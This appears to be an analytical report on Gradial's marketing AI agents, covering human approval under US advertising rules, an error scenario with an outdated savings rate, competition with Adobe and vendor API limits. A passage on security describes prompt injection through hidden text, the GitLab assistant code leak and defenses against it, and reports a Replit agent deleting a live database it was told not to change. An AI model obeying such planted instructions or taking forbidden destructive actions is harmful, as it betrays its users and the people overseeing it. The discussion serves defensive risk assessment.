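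There is good evidence that human reviewers miss violations. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, reviewed about 177,000 advertisements and other public communications that firms filed between 2023 and 2025. A qualified supervisor had to approve each one before the firm filed it. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), 24% of those filed before use and 10% of those filed afterwards still broke the rules. In total, supervisors had approved roughly 18,000 communications that broke the rules. Among new firms, 69% of first-year filings failed.

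But FINRA doesn't break the failures down by type. Software would probably catch a missing disclosure, but it is much less likely to catch a page that mentions every risk and still leaves readers too optimistic. The figures are a good reason to add automatic checks, but not to drop human approval.

### How much human approval remains?

Published accounts differ on how much people are involved when Gradial's agents publish. Axios wrote that the agents send their updates through a customer's existing approval processes. SiliconANGLE wrote that, according to Gradial, the agents get their work approved and then publish it "without any human involvement". That wording may be a loose paraphrase of the Axios report, which SiliconANGLE cites.

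Gradial's own descriptions of its review process also conflict. Launch text for its GEO feature, carried by The Agile Brand Guide's *Gradial Launches GEO Agent With Built-In Execution*, says fixes to a customer's website "get implemented immediately". Gradial's *From Analysis to Action*, the documentation for the same feature, says one click stages the fixes for review. Gradial promises on another web page that "Nothing skips review". One answer in its FAQ says nothing goes live until a human approves it, but another says customers can choose full review, spot checks or automatic approval for each type of task.

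Some of these statements are about different steps. Gradial's *Working with AEM Launches* describes two settings in Adobe Experience Manager. Under one, the agent edits a staged copy of the page, and someone reviews the copy, promotes it to the source page and then publishes that page. Under the other, the agent edits the source page directly, but the customer's staff still publish it as a separate step. A customer can also let Gradial do the publishing, in which case a human must explicitly approve every action, according to Gradial's *Content Updates*.

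The table shows how each account could be accurate for some customer.

| Arrangement | What people do | Account it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradial stages, staff publish (the default) | Review, promote and publish | Axios; "Nothing skips review" |
| Gradial publishes after approval | Approve the change | SiliconANGLE, if it meant only the publishing step |
| Spot checks | Read some of the changes | AWS's "reducing the need for manual authorization" |
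| Automatic approval, with publishing switched on | Set the policy beforehand | SiliconANGLE, read literally |

It is unclear whether the last arrangement exists. It would contradict the statement that publishing needs human approval every time, unless automatic approval only marks the task as finished and leaves the page staged. But Gradial's *AEM automation for governed content execution* says agents should publish autonomously "only within an explicitly approved release policy", which suggests that they can. Most likely, customers can set Gradial up to publish routine changes without human review, but few regulated customers do so for anything sensitive. None of Gradial's financial or health-care customers has published its settings. AWS's chief marketing officer told The Current that a human reviews its pages, but AWS isn't a bank or an insurer.

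A person may give "human approval on every action" without reviewing every change. In Gradial, a user can select many finished tasks and promote all their staged changes at once, so a bank could truthfully report that a person had approved 500 pages when that person had opened only three.

### Who has to review, and who is liable?

Under US law, who must check an advertisement depends on the product and on the kind of company selling it.

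| Rule | Review before publication | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210 (brokerage firms) | A registered principal, for most material that promotes a product | The firm, and sometimes the principal |
| SEC marketing rule (investment advisers) | No named reviewer, but the adviser needs written compliance procedures | The adviser |
| Medicare marketing rules (private Medicare plans) | The plan, which must also submit its marketing to the government | The plan, even if a contractor made the page |
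| FTC Act, section 5 (most other businesses) | None required | The advertiser, and sometimes an agency that helped |

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* is the hardest rule to combine with automatic approval. It defines a "retail communication" as anything written that reaches more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, which covers almost any public web page. A registered principal, a supervisor who has qualified for the role, must approve each one before the firm uses it. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt from this requirement, as is material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. A brokerage could therefore let an agent correct its branch opening hours without human review, but a principal would have to approve a page selling a fund before the agent published it.

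The firm must also keep a copy of each retail communication, the dates it was first and last used, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. Gradial's audit trail, which logs each change, the rules applied and what people approved or rejected, could supply much of this. But approval by a marketing manager who isn't a registered principal doesn't satisfy the rule, even if the software records it.

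In July 2026, FINRA proposed relaxing the requirement by letting each firm decide, based on risk, which kinds of communication need advance approval. It cited the "speed and volume" of AI-generated material as one difficulty with the present rule. Firms would remain fully responsible for the content, whether a human or an AI system produced it. FINRA is still reviewing comments and plans to file the change with the SEC, the federal securities regulator, in the second quarter of 2027. Advance approval remains legally required until the change takes effect.

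The SEC's marketing rule bars advisers from making untrue statements of material fact and requires them to be able to back up their factual claims. The SEC's 2019 proposal would also have required an employee to approve advertisements before use, but the final rule dropped this requirement. An adviser therefore has more freedom than a broker to let agents publish, as long as its written procedures are good enough to prevent violations. Many advisers' procedures may not be good enough, since Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how outside vendors should handle cybersecurity.

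Some companies, including Gradial's customer Vanguard, have both a brokerage and an advisory business, so one set of compliance rules in Gradial may not suit the whole company. From February 1, 2027, a change to Rule 2210 will let brokers publish certain performance projections, as advisers already can. But a securities lawyer warns in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) that the rules for brokers and advisers still aren't identical. Someone will have to update the affected rules in the software separately for each business by that date, or the agents will keep applying the old ones.

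Private insurers that sell Medicare plans may have to submit a marketing page to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services before publishing it. Under the 2025 rules, an insurer could use some lower-risk materials five days after submitting them, if it certified that they complied. For others, it had to wait for approval or for 45 days to pass without a decision. An agent can draft a page in ten minutes, but the insurer can't implement a GEO fix "immediately" if it changes the marketing of a Medicare plan's benefits or premiums. Kaiser Permanente sells Medicare plans, although Gradial hasn't said whether its work for Kaiser involves them.

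The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices across most of the economy, including by companies such as AWS. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so blaming the agent is no defence. An advertising agency or web designer can also be liable if it helped make a deceptive claim and knew, or should have known, that the claim was false. It is unclear how this would apply to a company whose software drafted the claim. The FTC has no power over banks, such as US Bank, and little over genuine nonprofits, such as Kaiser's health plan. Its authority over insurance that the states regulate is also limited.

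### One old rate on 500 pages

Suppose a bank cuts the rate on its savings account from 4.5% to 4% on a Monday. Someone updates the bank's product records but forgets to update the approved copy document the marketing team uses. On Tuesday, a marketer asks an agent to build 500 versions of the savings page for different cities and kinds of customer. Gradial advertises this sort of job in *Governed execution for financial services*, where it offers to push rate changes and disclosures across hundreds of pages at once.

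The agent copies 4.5% onto all 500 pages without error, so by one common measure it is 100% accurate. Every page also contains the required disclaimer in the approved wording, and they all pass the checks unless the bank has added one that compares the rate with its product records.

If staff typed the wrong rate by hand on 1% of pages, about five of the 500 pages in a job would be wrong. If the agent worked from a shared source that was out of date 1% of the time, the average would also be five wrong pages per job, but about 99 jobs in every 100 would have no errors and one would have all 500 pages wrong.

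This also changes how the bank should review the work. A reviewer who reads 20 of the hand-typed pages has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the five bad ones. Reading one of the agent's pages is enough to find the error, provided the reviewer checks it against the current product records. Checking against the copy document the agent used would miss the error even if the reviewer read all 500 pages, because they all match it.

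A customer who deposits $10,000 for a year will expect $450 in interest and get $400. If 2,000 people do this before anyone notices, the bank is responsible for a $100,000 shortfall. Federal Regulation DD bars inaccurate or misleading advertisements for deposit accounts. The FINRA and SEC rules don't apply, because a savings account is a deposit, not a security. Banking regulators can also act against deceptive advertising, and could order the bank to compensate its customers.

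Regulation DD also provides the basis for a simple safeguard. An advertisement that quotes a yield must state how long the yield will be available or the date on which it was accurate. If every page has a date, the software can reject any page whose date is more than, say, a week old. This wouldn't have caught Tuesday's mistake if the agent had put Tuesday's date beside Monday's old rate, so the date has to come from the product records along with the rate.

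Whether the bank could recover its losses from Gradial would depend on their contract and on what went wrong. Gradial's contracts with its regulated customers aren't public. Here an employee forgot to update a document. The bank would have a better claim if the document had been current and the agent had picked an old copy from another folder. Gradial's log of what the agent changed and who started the task would help establish which error happened, as long as it also showed which document the agent had read.

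The duties would be stricter if the 500 pages advertised a money market fund sold by the bank's brokerage arm. A principal would have to approve every page before use. FINRA doesn't require firms to refile a template when they only update its statistics, but a principal would still have to approve the update. The firm would normally have ten business days after first use to file new pages about the fund, and in 2025 FINRA took an average of 15 business days to review such filings. A wrong yield could therefore be public for five weeks before FINRA pointed it out.

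FINRA's proposed rule might not help much with publishing five hundred targeted pages that quote a fund's yield. Its risk factors include performance data and whether a communication seems tailored to a particular audience. Both would apply to these pages, so a cautious firm would probably still have a principal approve them in advance.

### Permissions and hidden instructions

An agent can do more damage if its account has more permissions than its task requires. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

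The equivalent for Gradial is to restrict the account its agents use in the customer's CMS. Gradial recommends limiting this account to the parts of the site where the agents work. However, its setup instructions for staged copies in Adobe Experience Manager require the "Replicate" permission on the source pages, which lets the account send content to the public site. A bank that follows the instructions may therefore give Gradial's account the power to publish, even if it has left publishing switched off in Gradial. The bank should ask whether staged copies work without that permission. Even an account that can edit only the savings pages can still put the wrong rate on all of them.

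A bank also needs to manage its own staff's permissions carefully. Gradial's *Roles & Permissions* warns that "There is no deny role". Permissions add up, so removing someone from a project doesn't block them if they also have access through a group. A workspace administrator can both create tasks and manage the rules that check them, so they could, in principle, relax a compliance rule and then run the task it would have stopped. Administrators can't publish a workspace's finished items, but they can transfer ownership of the workspace, and owners can publish. Gradial doesn't say whether administrators can transfer ownership to themselves. A bank would want its compliance department to control the rules and someone else to run the tasks.

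Hostile instructions are harder to guard against. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and it can't always distinguish them. In an attack called prompt injection, someone could hide a sentence in a document, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to add a link to a fake login page. In May 2025, the security company Legit Security showed that instructions hidden in a software project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, could make GitLab's AI assistant leak private code, a flaw GitLab has since fixed.

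Gradial's agents read a lot of material that other people wrote, including tickets, marked-up Word files, PDFs and spreadsheets. Some of it may come from outside agencies. GitLab's *Prompt guardrails* describes two defences, which are to separate untrusted material from the user's instructions and to scan it for attacks, which can then be logged or blocked. A scanner can miss an attack in unfamiliar wording, so it is safer to assume that some will get through. If the agent can only stage pages, a reviewer still has a chance to catch a successful attack before publication, but might well miss one altered link among hundreds.

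Gradial's *Native enterprise security and control* lists encryption, access controls, audit trails and SOC 2 Type 2 compliance. SOC 2 Type 2 is an auditor's report on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Gradial's *Security* adds that outside testers try to break into its systems at least once a year. These are sensible protections for customers' data, but a SOC 2 report doesn't show whether an agent will publish the right interest rate or resist prompt injection (hidden instructions). *Native enterprise security and control* doesn't mention prompt injection.

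Neither that page nor the June coverage by Axios and SiliconANGLE mentions an incident involving Gradial's software. This is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because funding news rarely covers a product's failures, and a bank that corrected an error on its site within the hour would have little reason to announce that an agent had made it.

### Reviewers who approve too quickly

Most of these safeguards rely on a person noticing an error, and people are worse at this when a computer has already given them an answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists by giving them suggested readings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Reviewing a web page is a different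 task, but a reviewer who sees green ticks beside the page is in a similar position.

High accuracy can make this worse. If 99% of an agent's changes are right, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will also be right 99% of the time, and may not hear about the errors for weeks. In its September guide to human oversight, Gradial warns that reviewers tire when every action needs the same approval, or when the evidence is scattered across several systems. It recommends reviewing only a sample of small, reversible changes and having a named person approve serious ones.

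This is good advice, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. Replacing one number on a page or updating the footer sounds minor, but either could change the terms of a loan. A bank should therefore sort changes by what they affect, however small the edit.

Gradial suggests showing the reviewer exactly what changed, which sources the agent used, which checks it passed and how the page will look. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning, which could help the reviewer or could make a wrong answer more persuasive. AWS also tells companies to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond, by passing the request to a second person or using a safe default. For a bank, the safe default has to be leaving the page unpublished.

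Gradial's most useful suggestion is to plant errors and see whether reviewers find them. A bank could add ten pages with a wrong rate to a month's work, then block publication of any that reviewers approved. If reviewers caught only six, the bank would know its human check was weak, which it couldn't learn from an approval log alone. The test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and ten pages give a rough estimate at best.

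Companies also need to know who is doing the reviewing. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for King Features, which supplies material to newspapers. The writer didn't check the list, and neither King Features nor the newspaper caught the errors. A bank that gets its copy from an agency, its pages from an agent and its approval from a busy manager could fail in the same way. FINRA's rule at least prevents a page from being approved without a named reviewer, because the firm has to record which principal approved it.

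## Can Gradial hold its place among Adobe, Salesforce, agencies and AI labs?

Arguing for Gradial, Tallmadge told Axios that marketers need one agent that can follow a piece of work through every system involved, rather than a separate agent for each step.

This makes most sense for a company that buys from several vendors. Suppose an insurer runs its main website on Adobe Experience Manager, an acquired firm's website on Sitecore, and its emails through Salesforce. When the terms of a policy change, all three need new wording. With a separate agent in each product, an employee has to give the same instruction three times and check that the agents made the same change. If a lawyer then rewords the disclaimer on the main site, someone has to remember to update the other two. A single agent with access to all three systems could make the correction everywhere and report what was still waiting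 for approval.

The research firm Forrester supports this view. In *Meet Digital Experience Tech's New Interface*, it tells companies with a custom mix of vendors that Gradial, or a system they build themselves on Claude, "can layer on top without a replatforming project". Replatforming means moving to a new CMS, which can take years. Forrester also suggests that companies planning such a move first ask whether a better orchestration layer would be enough.

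Gradial is also more neutral than the vendors. Adobe has little reason to build a good agent for moving pages out of Adobe Experience Manager, whereas Gradial has done a lot of migration work for AWS and for Perficient's clients.

Customers don't necessarily use the AI agent of the company that holds their data, either. Techzine (2026) cites a survey by a user group of SAP, the German maker of finance and supply-chain software. Only 3% of SAP customers used its AI assistant, Joule, in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. SAP objects that fewer than 100 organizations took part. The survey also shows customers choosing Microsoft, another large company, rather than a startup.

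### Adobe and the other content vendors

Adobe is Gradial's most dangerous competitor because it makes the CMS that many of Gradial's customers use. On June 10, 2026, a week before Gradial announced its Series C, Adobe (2026) released CX Enterprise Coworker, an agent that coordinates other agents across Adobe's marketing software and outside programs. Adobe calls it "the central intelligence layer for teams", which is close to Gradial's "system of work". More than 20,000 brands already use the applications that Coworker draws on.

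Adobe has extended its agents quickly since then. In August it released AI Collaborators for Workfront, the program in which its customers assign and track marketing work. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Adobe launches AI collaborators in Workfront workflows* that a team can assign a task to an agent as it would to a colleague. The agent returns the result to the same task for approval, and Workfront keeps a record. Adobe's marketing department was building collaborators that draft pages in Adobe Experience Manager, the work Gradial started with.

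In November, Adobe put Coworker inside several other companies' AI products, according to PYMNTS's *Adobe Integrates Marketing AI Agent in ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). *Adobe客戶體驗AI工具全面整合 進駐五大AI平台* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, lists seven connectors that Adobe also announced, including ones for Snowflake, Amazon Ads and Meta's advertising system. In June, The Next Web had contrasted Gradial with "a separate bot trapped inside each" tool, but by November that description no longer fit Adobe's agent.

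Adobe also has an advantage on price. It first offered Coworker as an add-on or a standalone product at an introductory price. Constantin (2026), in *Adobe makes CX Enterprise Coworker free for GenStudio customers*, reports that companies with a licence for GenStudio, Adobe's software for producing and delivering marketing content, now get Coworker at no extra cost. A Gradial customer with that licence can therefore try Coworker for free, and its finance department will probably question paying for Gradial as well.

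Adobe can build some controls more easily because it owns the platform. Its Coworker inherits the permissions, consent rules and data policies that a customer has already set up, whereas Gradial needs its own account in the customer's CMS with the right permissions. Adobe has also explained how its agents learn a brand's preferences. *Adobe expands AI assistant into creative workflows* (Gillin, 2026) reports that a system called Brand Intelligence infers rules from what reviewers approve and reject, and that administrators can inspect and override those rules. Gradial's overview of its own learning process doesn't specify whether administrators can do the same.

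There is little evidence yet of how well Coworker works or how many people use it. Adobe told Constantin that GenStudio had delivered 7.8 trillion assets in 2026, but Adobe counts an image each time a website or app loads it. This figure and the 20,000 brands describe the market Adobe can sell to. Coworker's reach depends on which Adobe products a customer has licensed. The insurer with two CMSs would want to know how well Coworker handles Sitecore, where Adobe has less experience and less to gain.

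Nicastro reports that Sitecore's Agentic Studio has 20 agents for jobs from campaign planning to content migration, and that a smaller vendor, Kontent.ai, sells a CMS whose agents handle translation and governance. Forrester also names Optimizely and Acquia among the vendors laying the foundations for agents that work across systems. Salesforce sells agents called Agentforce and announced in April 2026 that outside agents could also use its data and workflows directly. The insurer may soon have a capable agent in every product it uses, which would strengthen Gradial's argument about duplication but also give the insurer several free or cheap alternatives.

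*What agents need to operate your content*, by Melvær, an employee of the CMS company Sanity, reports that Sanity has recorded about 2.5 million agent actions from 20,000 organizations. That averages only about 125 actions each, so many of the organizations are probably still experimenting. In an earlier report, Sanity found that 91% of the activity involved existing content, such as editing, translating and migrating it, and 9% was new writing. This supports Gradial's decision to concentrate on execution, at least among customers whose content is as well organised as Sanity's. But those agents used Sanity's own connection and didn't need Gradial.

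### GEO firms and companies that build their own agents

Gradial said in its June announcement that it publishes the changes its GEO software recommends, and that this is "the part no one else in the category does". That lead is unlikely to last, because Adobe (2026) had already announced agents in April for both brand visibility and the content supply chain. It is unclear whether those agents carried a recommendation through to a published page, but Adobe owned the software for both recommending and publishing changes.

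A specialist such as Profound already has detailed data on what AI systems cite. To change a customer's website itself, it needs access to the customer's CMS, and vendors such as Sanity now offer a standard connection that any agent can use. The data and that access may be enough for a small company where one person approves everything. At a bank, the specialist would also have to deal with legal review, brand rules and hundreds of existing components, and Gradial has a head start there. A bank could also use both firms, passing the specialist's recommendations to Gradial's agents.

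A large company can also build its own agent on a general model instead of using a specialist, as Forrester suggests. Most of the parts are available. Salesforce offers more than 60 tools that an agent can call from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Workfront accepts agents built on Claude. Melvær describes a team that pointed an agent at the structure of its Sanity site and got a working page with the right blocks and number of cards.

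A working page is the easy part, though, because the company would also have to build and maintain a library of approved patterns, automatic checks, an audit trail and a review screen, updating them whenever the CMS or the model changed. Forrester advises companies to reserve custom software for things their competitors can't easily buy. Filling in a CMS correctly is valuable but doesn't set a bank apart from other banks, so buying is probably the better choice for most.

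Even AWS, which has its own AI models and plenty of engineers, bought page assembly from Gradial and kept control of only its quality rules. AWS is also Gradial's supplier, so it is an imperfect example.

The AI labs could also sell directly to marketing departments. Madrona compares Gradial to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several companies. The comparison is less reassuring than Madrona intends, because Anthropic supplies both Cursor and Gradial, and it also sells Claude Code, which competes with Cursor. Gradial writes in its May white paper that "Agents are commodity. Models are commodity." If so, a lab could match Gradial's agents fairly easily, and Gradial's advantage would have to come from knowing each customer's approved patterns, compliance rules and past reviewer corrections.

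### Who controls access to the software?

Gradial's agents connect to other companies' software mainly through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send data and instructions to another. The software's owner decides who may use its API and on what terms, so Gradial depends on Adobe, Salesforce and Sitecore for access while competing with their agents.

SAP has shown how much a vendor can restrict that access. In April 2026 it changed its API policy to bar AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" without its approval, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026). That description fits almost any agent, and SAP's overview (2026) confirms that autonomous agents may connect "only via an endorsed SAP architecture".

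An outside agent that needs SAP's business context must now send its request to Joule. Joule then uses its own model to interpret a request the first agent has already interpreted, so the customer pays for the reasoning twice, and the second interpretation may differ from the first. SAP also planned a gateway with simpler access and a charge for each call.

SAP says the policy protects a platform that many customers share. This is a real concern, because one agent can make thousands of requests in a day. But SAP could have handled heavy traffic by limiting requests. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that SAP should have charged for its better features without banning competitors, and that it banned them because its own AI was behind.

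Gradial has not named SAP among the systems it connects to, so the policy may not affect it. But Forrester responded to the policy by telling SAP's customers to freeze new multi-year contracts with outside AI vendors that needed SAP data, unless SAP granted exceptions in writing. If Adobe announced a similar policy, Gradial could lose sales even before Adobe blocked any requests.

Other vendors have imposed limits or charges. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, concludes that building a business on other companies' systems has become riskier.

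| Vendor | Terms for outside software | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce | From May 2025, one request a minute, with up to 15 messages in each | Tunguz |
| ServiceNow, which makes software for managing work requests | From May 2026, a charge for each action an outside agent completes | PYMNTS |
| Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems | 5,000 MCP requests a day or 50,000 a month, with some exceptions | PYMNTS |

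Under Slack's limit, a program could read at most 21,600 messages a day, so reading a million would take more than six weeks. Salesforce also stopped outside applications, including those of Glean, which sells AI search for companies, from keeping long-term copies of Slack data. Salesforce told Reuters that it was protecting customers' data (Cyprus Mail, 2025). In October it offered outside developers a way to search Slack's data live, through tools that Salesforce controlled. Salesforce's *Slack Expands Platform to Power Secure, Context-Aware AI Apps and Agents* (2025) presents this access as secure and flexible.

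ServiceNow's charge could affect Gradial directly because, according to Axios, Gradial's agents use ServiceNow. Techzine praised ServiceNow for opening its workflows to any agent, while a JPMorgan analyst quoted by PYMNTS said the charge was effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents. Both descriptions are fair, since any agent can use the workflows if the customer pays. In September, Gradial argued on its blog that marketers need predictable AI spending and that usage-based prices discourage personalisation. Even if Gradial charged a fixed fee, a customer's total bill would still rise with each action that another vendor charged for.

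A cap like Datadog's could be worse for a company that publishes a lot. If a CMS vendor adopted it and each page needed 300 records, sent one per request, an agent could build about 170 pages a month, a fifth of what AWS publishes. A well-designed interface would let an agent send many records at once, but the vendor would also decide whether to offer that.

MCP reduces the technical part of this risk. Once a vendor publishes an MCP server, Gradial doesn't have to write and maintain a special connector for that product. But the vendor still chooses which actions the server allows and how much they cost. SAP's paid gateway and Datadog's capped service both use MCP. An agent that was shut out could try to operate the software through a browser, but a vendor can forbid that too. SAP's policy bans workarounds that use proxies, custom code or impersonation.

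MCP also helps Gradial's competitors. If every CMS has a standard connection, a GEO firm or a bank's own engineers can use it as easily as Gradial can, so Gradial's collection of connectors becomes less valuable.

Adobe probably won't copy SAP. Coworker needs access to other companies' data and AI platforms, and those companies could shut Adobe out if it did the same to them. Adobe has also said that Coworker works with AI platforms from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a closed system would be an awkward change of direction.

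A more likely danger for Gradial is that Adobe continues to give it access to its software but takes control of the workflow. Workfront can already send a task to an outside agent, collect the result and manage the approval. Gradial could become one of those agents, leaving Adobe with the brief, the records and the relationship with the manager. Adobe could then send the next task to a cheaper agent.

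### Does Gradial want to connect the old software or replace it?

A month before Tallmadge described Gradial as "AI glue", the company published a white paper complaining that marketers had become the "human glue" between disconnected systems. Gradial dismissed "orchestration platforms" and similar products as a repeat of the mistake that caused the mess, arguing that another product on top of the stack "deepens it" rather than collapsing it.

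In that paper, Gradial proposes replacing the stack. It predicts that the CMS and DAM will either become part of its agents or its content infrastructure, or disappear. It also tells marketing leaders to identify which software contracts due for renewal within 18 months "merely hold context", because it says ACI will absorb that category.

These positions give customers conflicting advice about what to buy today. If adding another layer makes the problem worse, then Gradial's main product makes it worse too. Martechvibe quotes Tallmadge saying that Gradial "was built with a focus on orchestration from day one". Gradial was still adding connections to other companies' products in September, and one diagram in the white paper shows its agents publishing to a CMS and a DAM.

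The two positions make more sense as a sequence. A bank won't replace its CMS on the word of a three-year-old startup, but it may let that startup update a few hundred pages inside the CMS it has. Through that work, Gradial's software learns which components, rules and images the bank uses. Gradial can then offer to store that information itself, and when the old contract comes up for renewal, the bank may find that it no longer needs the old CMS. Gradial's experience of moving pages between systems would help with the switch. The white paper similarly recommends starting with one small workflow that a company can move within a quarter.

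The sequence would also protect Gradial from the vendors. Tunguz advises startups to respond to closed interfaces by owning their technology from end to end. If a customer's website ran entirely on ACI, Gradial could change its pages without Adobe's permission.

But Gradial has published good results only for the first stage. The white paper's AWS example used AWS's existing CMS, so it supports orchestration, the approach the paper criticises. Forrester recommends Gradial because customers can keep their current systems, so its recommendation also supports only orchestration. It advises customers to treat those systems as strategic stores of content, permissions and history, which gives them good reason to buy Gradial's agents but little reason to buy ACI.

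Melvær reports that agents now come up in about a quarter of Sanity's conversations with customers, but that "nobody on those calls asks whether the CMS is dead". Customers ask how to limit what an agent can change at once, or how to keep a chatbot from inventing prices. People who contact a CMS company are less likely to want to abolish the CMS. Still, their concerns suggest that companies want better controls around the content they have, and Gradial can sell those without replacing anything.

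Announcing the second stage early also has drawbacks. Gradial has said publicly that it hopes to take over some of Adobe's contracts, but its agents still need Adobe's interfaces. It has also made itself less neutral. Once Gradial sells its own content storage, the insurer with two CMSs has to ask whether Gradial's advice to drop one benefits the insurer or mainly Gradial.

### Agencies as partners and competitors

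Gradial sells through agencies and consultancies whose labour it aims to replace. In its June announcement, Gradial called agency handoffs "a critical bottleneck" and said its agents replace "multi-week manual services". The white paper says agents now do work that once took "armies of contractors".

An agency that charges by the hour has a reason to resist Gradial's software. One 700-page update reportedly fell from 1,700 hours of work to 85. If an agency had done that update at a hypothetical $100 an hour, its fee would have dropped from $170,000 to $8,500. If the agency charged a fixed $85,000 instead, the client would pay half the original fee and the agency would earn $1,000 for each hour of work, before paying Gradial. Agencies that move to fixed prices early could do very well until competitors with the same software undercut them.

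This helps explain why agencies would work with Gradial despite the threat. Clients can buy the software without them, so agencies may prefer to sell it themselves and keep the strategy, setup and oversight work. Forrester reports that 63% of senior marketing decision-makers at companies that sell to other businesses are slowing hiring until they understand how AI will affect their organization. Those companies may still pay an agency to work that out.

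Gradial and Stagwell announced a partnership in November 2025 that included joint sales work and an unspecified number of client pilots, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Partners With Agentic AI Firm Gradial*. Besides moving clients' content, Perficient now plans to design their systems, manage the changes to their teams and sell joint products, including "Zero-Ops Content Pipeline". Gradial is probably too small to provide that much consulting itself.

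Neither partner depends on Gradial. Stagwell announced a marketing platform with the data company Palantir in the same month. In April 2026, Adobe (2026) named Stagwell, WPP, Omnicom, Publicis, Havas and dentsu among the agencies building services on its AI. Accenture, Deloitte Digital, IBM and several other consultancies were doing the same. An agency that offers both Gradial and Adobe can recommend the product that suits the client or the one that earns the agency more.

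Perficient and Gradial share intellectual property from their joint work, such as industry-specific instructions for agents. This could keep Perficient loyal, because the instructions should work best with the software they were written for. It is unclear whether Perficient could also use them with Adobe's agents. If it could, Gradial would be helping to train a consultancy that might later sell a competitor's product.

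### How many marketing departments use agents?

Most companies had tried AI in marketing by 2025, but far fewer relied on it. Gradial's white paper cites two publications from that year. McKinsey's *Reinventing marketing workflows with agentic AI* reports that roughly 90% of chief marketing officers were testing AI applications, while fewer than 10% had complete workflows that produced measurable value. MarTech's *Why AI adoption is high but integration is failing in martech* reports that 90.3% of companies used AI agents, but 23.3% had them in production and 6.3% had fully integrated AI into their marketing software.

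Gradial uses these figures to argue that companies can't move from trials to real use without new infrastructure. It puts the 6.3% in its main text and the 23.3% in a footnote, although the 23.3% better measures how many companies had put agents to work. It also says McKinsey found that fewer than one in ten companies had deployed AI in "governed, system-of-record workflows". That is a different test from McKinsey's, because a bank could use agents in a well-controlled process and still be unable to show that they had made money. The two reports show a large gap between trying AI and depending on it, but they don't show that old software caused it. Cautious lawyers, small budgets and unreliable models could also have caused it.

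The figures are also at least a year old, and agents have become much better since. Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. That forecast counts software products, so it is a better guide to how many competitors Gradial will face than to how many marketing departments use agents. Forrester still describes adoption as early, with many organizations checking their controls and readiness before they expand production use.

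If only about a quarter of companies had agents in production in 2025, most of the market was still open when Gradial raised its Series C. Adobe can reach much of that market through its existing contracts, and companies that do nearly all their marketing in Adobe's software now have little reason to start with Gradial. Gradial's best prospects are companies with several CMSs, an upcoming migration or strict rules that apply across many systems. Many large corporations fit that description, so Gradial can probably hold a place among its much bigger competitors as long as they keep giving its agents access on reasonable terms.

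## What does a $675 million valuation say about the business?

Investors in the Series C bought less than a tenth of Gradial. The $675 million valuation applies the price they paid per share to all the company's shares, including those set aside for employees' stock options. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, give the example of the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. At that price, Square's 388 million shares came to $6 billion, which the press reported as the company's value, although the new investors had paid only $150 million.

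Gradial hasn't published its share price or share count, and Axios doesn't say whether the $675 million includes the new $65 million. If it does, Gradial was worth $610 million before the round and the investors bought about 9.6% of it. If it doesn't, Gradial was worth $740 million after the round and they bought about 8.8%. The first reading is more likely, because the venture capital industry normally quotes the value after the round, called the post-money valuation.

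The new cash also slightly inflates Gradial's progress since December, when GeekWire put the company's value at $350 million. If both figures are post-money, $65 million of the $325 million increase is the money the new investors put in. Assuming Gradial issued no other shares in between, the price of an existing share rose by about 74%, while the valuation rose by 93%. That is still a very large gain for shareholders in six months.

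### Who would get the money in a sale?

A buyer of the whole company might pay much more or less than $675 million, and the shareholders probably wouldn't divide the money equally. Founders and employees usually hold common shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before common shareholders get anything. Under standard terms, an investor can take back the original investment or convert to common shares and take a proportional part of the price, whichever is worth more.

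Gradial's terms aren't public, but they are probably close to this standard. In the law firm Cooley's report on the quarter when Gradial raised its Series C, *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), 95.8% of deals had a preference equal to the original investment, and in 96.4% investors had to choose between the preference and a share of the price. The law firm Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026) also describes more generous terms for investors as rare.

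If Gradial sold for $200 million, the Series C investors could convert their shares and receive 9.6% of that, about $19 million, but they would do better to take back their $65 million. The Series B investors would also take back their $35 million, leaving $100 million for the founders, employees and earliest investors to share.

| Shareholders | Share of Gradial | Value at the June price | Equal split of $200 million | Split with preferences |
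|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C investors | 9.6% | $65 million | $19 million | $65 million |
| Series B investors | 9.0% | $61 million | $18 million | $35 million |
| Everyone else | 81.3% | $549 million | $163 million | $100 million |

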